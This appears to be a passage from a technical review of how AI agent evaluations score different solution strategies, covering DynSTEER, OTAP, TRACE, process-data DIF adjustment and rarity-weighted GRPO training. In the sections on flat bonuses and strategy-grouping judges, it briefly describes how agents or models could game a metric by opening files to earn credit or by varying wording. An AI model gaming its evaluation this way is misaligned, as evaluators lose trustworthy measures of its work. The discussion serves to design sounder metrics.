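Correctness comes from checks of the final answer and files. Depending on the task, process credit may reflect whether the agent used the required tools, took required steps in order or avoided redundant ones, or it may come from a task-specific rubric. The safety factor lowers the score according to how serious a violation was, and the last factor penalizes tool calls beyond the estimated optimal number.

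In one scheduling task, two agents might read the constraints in different orders, reason differently and write different schedules that are equally good. Both get full marks for correctness. Each also gets a process score of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4 from a rubric, based on which inputs the agent read and what it wrote, without comparing its steps to a reference trajectory. Even a process score of 0.4 would lower the overall score by only 0.21. The order of steps matters only when the task requires it, for example when the agent needs approval before acting.

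The formula still deducts process credit for some departures, such as guessing without reading required evidence or claiming to have sent a required message without sending it.

Missing process credit can lower the score of a correct, safe attempt by at most 0.35, but an unusual route that takes more calls can lose further marks through the excess-call penalty. Even with this limit, a fully correct attempt with no process credit scores 0.65, below the 0.675 for a half-correct attempt with full process credit.

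Xiao illustrates the rules for alternative routes with five cases, which are not measured results. The paper also tests other weights. Across 39 sets of results, weighting correctness and process equally gave nearly the same ranking (a rank correlation of 0.96), although at least one entry moved 14 places. As with GISAgentBench, agreement between averages is little evidence that the metric treats unusual routes fairly.

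### Several valid routes in DynSTEER

Adding references is harder when nobody has recorded the alternatives. The merged prefix trees described earlier need successful runs. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model write several plans before the agent starts. The model receives the task and the available tools but not the reference solution or hidden tests.

DynSTEER tries to generate six plans, each listing the milestones that the model predicts every valid solution must reach. A program discards plans with unknown tools, circular dependencies or other formal errors. It then keeps the milestones that appear in more than half of the remaining plans (at least four if all six remain). It applies the same rule to the order of milestones and removes redundant ordering links. If two milestones don't depend on each other, the agent can reach them in either order.

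During the run, an action can complete a milestone only after the agent has completed everything that milestone depends on. When the agent completes a milestone, DynSTEER scores the work leading up to it on qualities such as progress, efficiency and safety, so detours and retries still affect the score. It can also stop a run after a dangerous action, a very low stage score or 16 observations without progress.

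The majority vote removes a step that only one or two plans require. If three plans reproduce a bug by running it and three find the cause by reading, neither step becomes required. But if four plans include a reproduction run, an agent that correctly finds the cause by reading won't complete that milestone, and DynSTEER may stop it for lack of progress. This risk is considerable because one model writes all six plans and may include the same unnecessary step in most of them. The prompt tells the model to include only necessary milestones, which should help if it can recognize them.

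Shi and colleagues compared DynSTEER's milestones with expert ones on ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tool use. DynSTEER's graphs included 81.9% of the tool operations in the experts' graphs. Of the operations in DynSTEER's graphs, 84.0% also appeared in the experts' graphs. The other 16% could be harmless differences or unnecessary requirements. The researchers did not separately test valid but unusual runs.

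They also report that DynSTEER separated four models more clearly than an evaluation of whole trajectories did. A measure of this separation rose from 0.027 to 0.050 on ToolSandbox and from 0.032 to 0.086 on 39 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Greater separation is useful if it reflects differences in quality, but a metric that penalizes one model's usual strategy would also push the models' scores apart.

Stopping runs early saved 17.7% of the steps on ToolSandbox. In one case, an agent setting a reminder made four faulty calls before it found the right tool, and the benchmark's evaluator gave the completed run a perfect score. DynSTEER scored one stage 0.27 and would have stopped the run there. The low score may be fair, but stopping the agent would have turned a success into a failure. Since the researchers replayed complete trajectories, they could test the stopping rule directly by measuring how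 many of the runs it would have stopped went on to succeed.

### Matching dependencies with optimal transport

Barazandeh, Majumdar and Michailidis (2026) take another approach in OTAP, which uses structure-aware optimal transport to evaluate agents' planning and execution. Optimal transport matches the steps of one trajectory with those of another so that the total difference between matched steps is as small as possible.

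Optimal transport ignores the order of steps unless it is given further information. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that it can match parts of two trajectories that are far apart in time or in reverse order. Ignoring order is fine for two independent searches, but not for an agent that cancels a flight before checking whether the ticket is refundable.

Comparing dependencies can distinguish these cases. As in action-graph similarity, each trajectory becomes a graph whose arrows show which steps use earlier results. One standard way to compare such graphs is the fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which *Hierarchical Credit Assignment for RLVR on Fused Gromov-Wasserstein Geometry* (2026) uses for models' reasoning. In simplified form, it is the smallest value, over all possible matchings, of

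(1 − *w*) × difference between matched steps + *w* × difference between their links

where *w* sets the importance of the links.

In this invented example, the reference looks up a reservation, checks the refund policy, cancels the flight and confirms the cancellation to the customer. The cancellation uses the results of the first two steps, and the confirmation uses the result of the cancellation. Any two different steps have a difference of 1, and *w* is 0.5. All three attempts have the same longest-common-subsequence score.

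| Attempt | Longest common subsequence | Distance by steps alone | Distance with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| policy, look up, cancel, confirm | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| cancel, look up, policy, confirm | 3/4 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| look up, ask a supervisor about refunds, cancel, confirm | 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

When the metric compares links, the harmless change of order adds no distance. The careless attempt gets a distance of 0.0625 because 2 of the 16 possible links are missing. The third attempt is sound, but it is twice as far from the reference because asking a supervisor counts as a completely different step from reading the policy.

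The difference between two steps could instead depend on what each step is for. The survey describes a similar idea in robot learning, where a method matches movements by where the robot is heading instead of how each position looks. If the difference between asking a supervisor and reading the policy were 0.1 instead of 1, the third attempt's distance would fall to 0.0125. Someone would still have to decide that the two steps serve the same purpose, or train a model to do so. Evaluators who use OTAP or a similar method should test it on attempts like the third, because changing only the order of the reference steps would not reveal the problem.

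### Scoring without references in TRACE

*Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), from the Korean university KAIST, presents TRACE, which doesn't use references. TRACE first converts a trajectory into an "evidence bank", a list of every tool call with its input and output. An AI judge then uses the list to assess three qualities.

- **Efficiency** is the number of pieces of evidence the final answer needed, divided by the number the agent collected.
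- **Hallucination** means that a thought doesn't follow from the evidence collected up to that point.
- **Adaptivity** is whether the agent switches to a sensible alternative after a tool fails.

Because the evidence comes from the agent's own run, two agents can use different tools and both get full marks. Kim and colleagues tested TRACE on tasks with several valid trajectories. With Claude as the judge, it scored 98.7 on this subset, compared with 77.3 for PIPA, another evaluation method. This test comes closer to what an evaluator needs than the illustrations for ClawProBench or the comparison with expert graphs for DynSTEER, but it still doesn't compare the scores of equally good solutions that use different strategies.

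The definitions could favor some strategies. If an agent collects five pieces of evidence and its answer needs three, its efficiency is 0.6. The other two count as waste, which seems right if they came from aimless searches, but not if a careful agent used them to rule out another cause or confirm a surprising result. Similarly, a judge might treat sound background knowledge as hallucination because no tool call supports it.

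In the study by Yan and colleagues, TRACE added no predictive value beyond final status and cost. That result may not apply to other tasks, but a metric can accept many solution strategies and still do little to predict which work is good.

### Adjusting scores by strategy

An evaluator who can't change the check might consider giving read-first fixes a flat bonus. If the old reproduction check is worth 10 marks, these fixes lose about 2.1 marks on average because of it, so a bonus of 2.1 would make the averages equal.

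The bonus would make almost every individual score wrong. The 52 read-first fixes that already passed would each receive 12.1 marks out of 10, and the 21 that the rewritten check newly accepts would each receive 2.1 instead of 10. The bonus would also be too large for acceptable fixes, where read-first fixes would average 3.6 marks and run-first fixes 3.0. It would be too small for good fixes, where the averages would be 5.6 and 6.0. Every bad read-first run would also receive the bonus.

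A flat bonus is easy to game because an agent could earn it by opening a few files before running anything, whether or not it learned the cause. To fool the rewritten check, an agent would at least have to produce an explanation that convinced the judge. The bonus would also become outdated if a new read-first model routinely confirmed the bug before editing, because that model would pass the old check and still receive a bonus meant to offset a penalty that no longer applied to it.

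A subtler adjustment uses test-takers' actions instead of their group membership. Chen, Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data*, studied 8,398 adults from 17 countries who answered 13 computer problems in an international skills survey. The computer logged every click, drag and keystroke. The researchers measured how much each pair of action sequences differed and summarized these differences as 100 numerical features per person for each problem.

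They assume that an unwanted trait, such as unfamiliarity with a mouse, affects the answers alongside the skill being tested. In the logistic version, the log-odds of a right answer are

*d* + *a*₀*θ* + *a*₁*η* + *λZ*

where *d* reflects how easy the problem is, *θ* is the skill, *η* is the unwanted trait and *Z* is the person's group. The method estimates *η* as a weighted sum of the process features. It chooses the weights so that, once *θ* and *η* are in the model, adding the group improves the fit as little as possible. It then sets *λ* to zero and estimates everyone's skill again. Two people with the same answers and actions therefore get the same score, whatever their group.

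In simulations of 200 to 1,000 people, where the true skill was known, the method greatly reduced the difference in average error between groups. It also reduced the measured DIF in the real survey. One problem in the survey asked people to sort emailed replies to a party invitation into folders. Older people did worse on it than younger people with the same estimated skill, and the estimated trait was strongly related to dragging and dropping emails. Of the people who used drag-and-drop, 74.4% got the problem right, compared with 26.3% of those who did not.

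But the survey was meant to measure people's ability to use digital technology, and moving emails between folders is arguably part of that ability. If so, the adjustment removed some of the skill along with the DIF. The data can't show whether this happened, because nobody knows the respondents' true skill.

The adjustment can also leave a problem providing little information about the skill. On a problem about buying a photography book, adjusting for age reduced the statistical information about *θ* from 0.507 to 0.007 in the logistic model. The process features are so detailed that they perfectly predict whether the answer was right, so the "unwanted trait" can account for most of the result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this loss and suggest that a future method should weigh it against the reduction in DIF. In their linear model, however, information about the skill increased slightly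 for most problems.

For AI agents, the same method could use features such as the number of searches or the timing of the first test. But if read-first agents really did verify their fixes less often, the method might wrongly adjust for weak verification and remove a fair penalty. An evaluator should therefore decide which features are irrelevant to quality before fitting the model, and keep verification out of the adjustment. The evaluator should also publish the unadjusted scores.

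### Giving rare strategies more weight in training

A developer may also want to keep a model from losing unusual strategies during training. *Rewarding the Rare* does this with a change to the training method GRPO. A larger model from the same family groups the answers to each problem by strategy. If *f* answers share a strategy, the training signal for each is

(1 / *f*^*α*) × (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

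where *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much rarity matters. An *α* of zero gives ordinary GRPO.

Suppose a model answers a problem eight times. Six answers use a common strategy, and four of these are right. Two others each use a strategy of their own, and one of these is right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* set to 1, the signals are:

| Answer | Ordinary GRPO | With the rarity weight |
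|---|---|---|
| Common and right | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Rare and right | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Common and wrong | −1.29 | −0.22 |
| Rare and wrong | −1.29 | −1.29 |

Unlike a flat bonus, this never rewards a wrong answer for being unusual. But it penalizes a rare mistake six times as heavily as a common one, which could discourage a promising strategy that the model hasn't mastered. If all eight answers are right, every signal is zero, so rarity has no effect.

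The method increased the chance of finding a right answer within several tries. For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME, a US mathematics competition, the average success rate over budgets of 1 to 64 tries was 0.160, compared with 0.116 after ordinary training and 0.131 before training. The gains over ordinary training were much smaller in physics (0.236 against 0.228) and medicine (0.564 against 0.560).

The researchers also checked strategies by hand on 20 AIME problems, using lists of human methods. In 32 tries per problem, the newly trained model found more of these methods than the original model on four problems and the same share on the other 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five methods, while the original model found two. This is good evidence that the model's range didn't shrink on those problems, but the comparison doesn't include a model with ordinary training.

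The results depend on the judge that sorts the answers. If the judge counts different wordings of one strategy as separate strategies, the model can earn extra credit by varying its wording. Given what Lee and colleagues found with a similar bonus, a developer should have people or a different judge measure the strategies after training.

The rarity weight also can't correct a biased reward. Suppose all eight answers are equally sound, but a process reward model gives 0.9 to seven familiar ones and 0.5 to an unusual one. The unusual answer's signal is −2.65, which the rarity weight leaves unchanged. The weight also cuts each familiar answer's positive signal from 0.38 to 0.05. The developer should repair the reward first, or use one that depends only on whether the answer is right.

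### Unseen strategies and new models

Evaluators can simulate an unseen strategy by leaving out a known one. For a metric with references, they remove every solution that uses the strategy, rebuild the metric and score the removed solutions. For a rubric, someone who hasn't seen the strategy writes the checks. If sound solutions that use the strategy score much lower than they did under the original version, the metric will probably also score sound solutions too low when they use a new strategy.

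This test should pair each sound solution with a flawed one that uses the same strategy. If the sound solution fixes a bug by reading the code first, for example, the flawed one might also start by reading but misidentify the faulty line. If the metric gives both solutions high scores, the correction has raised scores without making the metric better at separating sound uses of the strategy from flawed ones. If both scores are low, the metric still penalizes the strategy itself.

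Each new model needs a smaller version of the same audit, in which experts can review a random sample of its solutions, plus extra ones that fit no known strategy or have a good result but a low process score. The random sample is needed to estimate error rates, because the extra solutions are chosen for being unusual. Even if the metric passes 30 out of 30 sound solutions that use a new strategy, its true rejection rate for such solutions could still be nearly 10%.

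The audit needs to be repeated when the agent's software changes, even if the model stays the same. Xiao ran four models on the same 68 tasks in three agent frameworks. One model's score changed by as much as 0.072 between frameworks, and no framework was best for every model. Switching versions of a single framework changed a model's score by up to 0.052, slightly more than the largest gap between the four models within any one version (0.041).

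Xiao recommends publishing the versions of the model, framework, benchmark and checks with each score, along with the rules for retries and any earlier exposure to the tasks. Readers also need the outcome and process scores separately, and the evidence on how the metric treats each strategy. For the rewritten check, that evidence could look like this:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Evidence that the agent found the cause before editing |
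| Sound fixes tested | 150 run-first and 110 read-first |
| Matched gap | 1.8 points in favor of run-first (95% interval about −8 to 12) |
| Known-bad runs accepted | 9 of 60, up from 6 of 60 under the old check |
| Test on new tasks | Not yet done |
| Untested strategies | Fixes that mix running and reading, and fixes found through the project's history |
| Adjustment by strategy | None |
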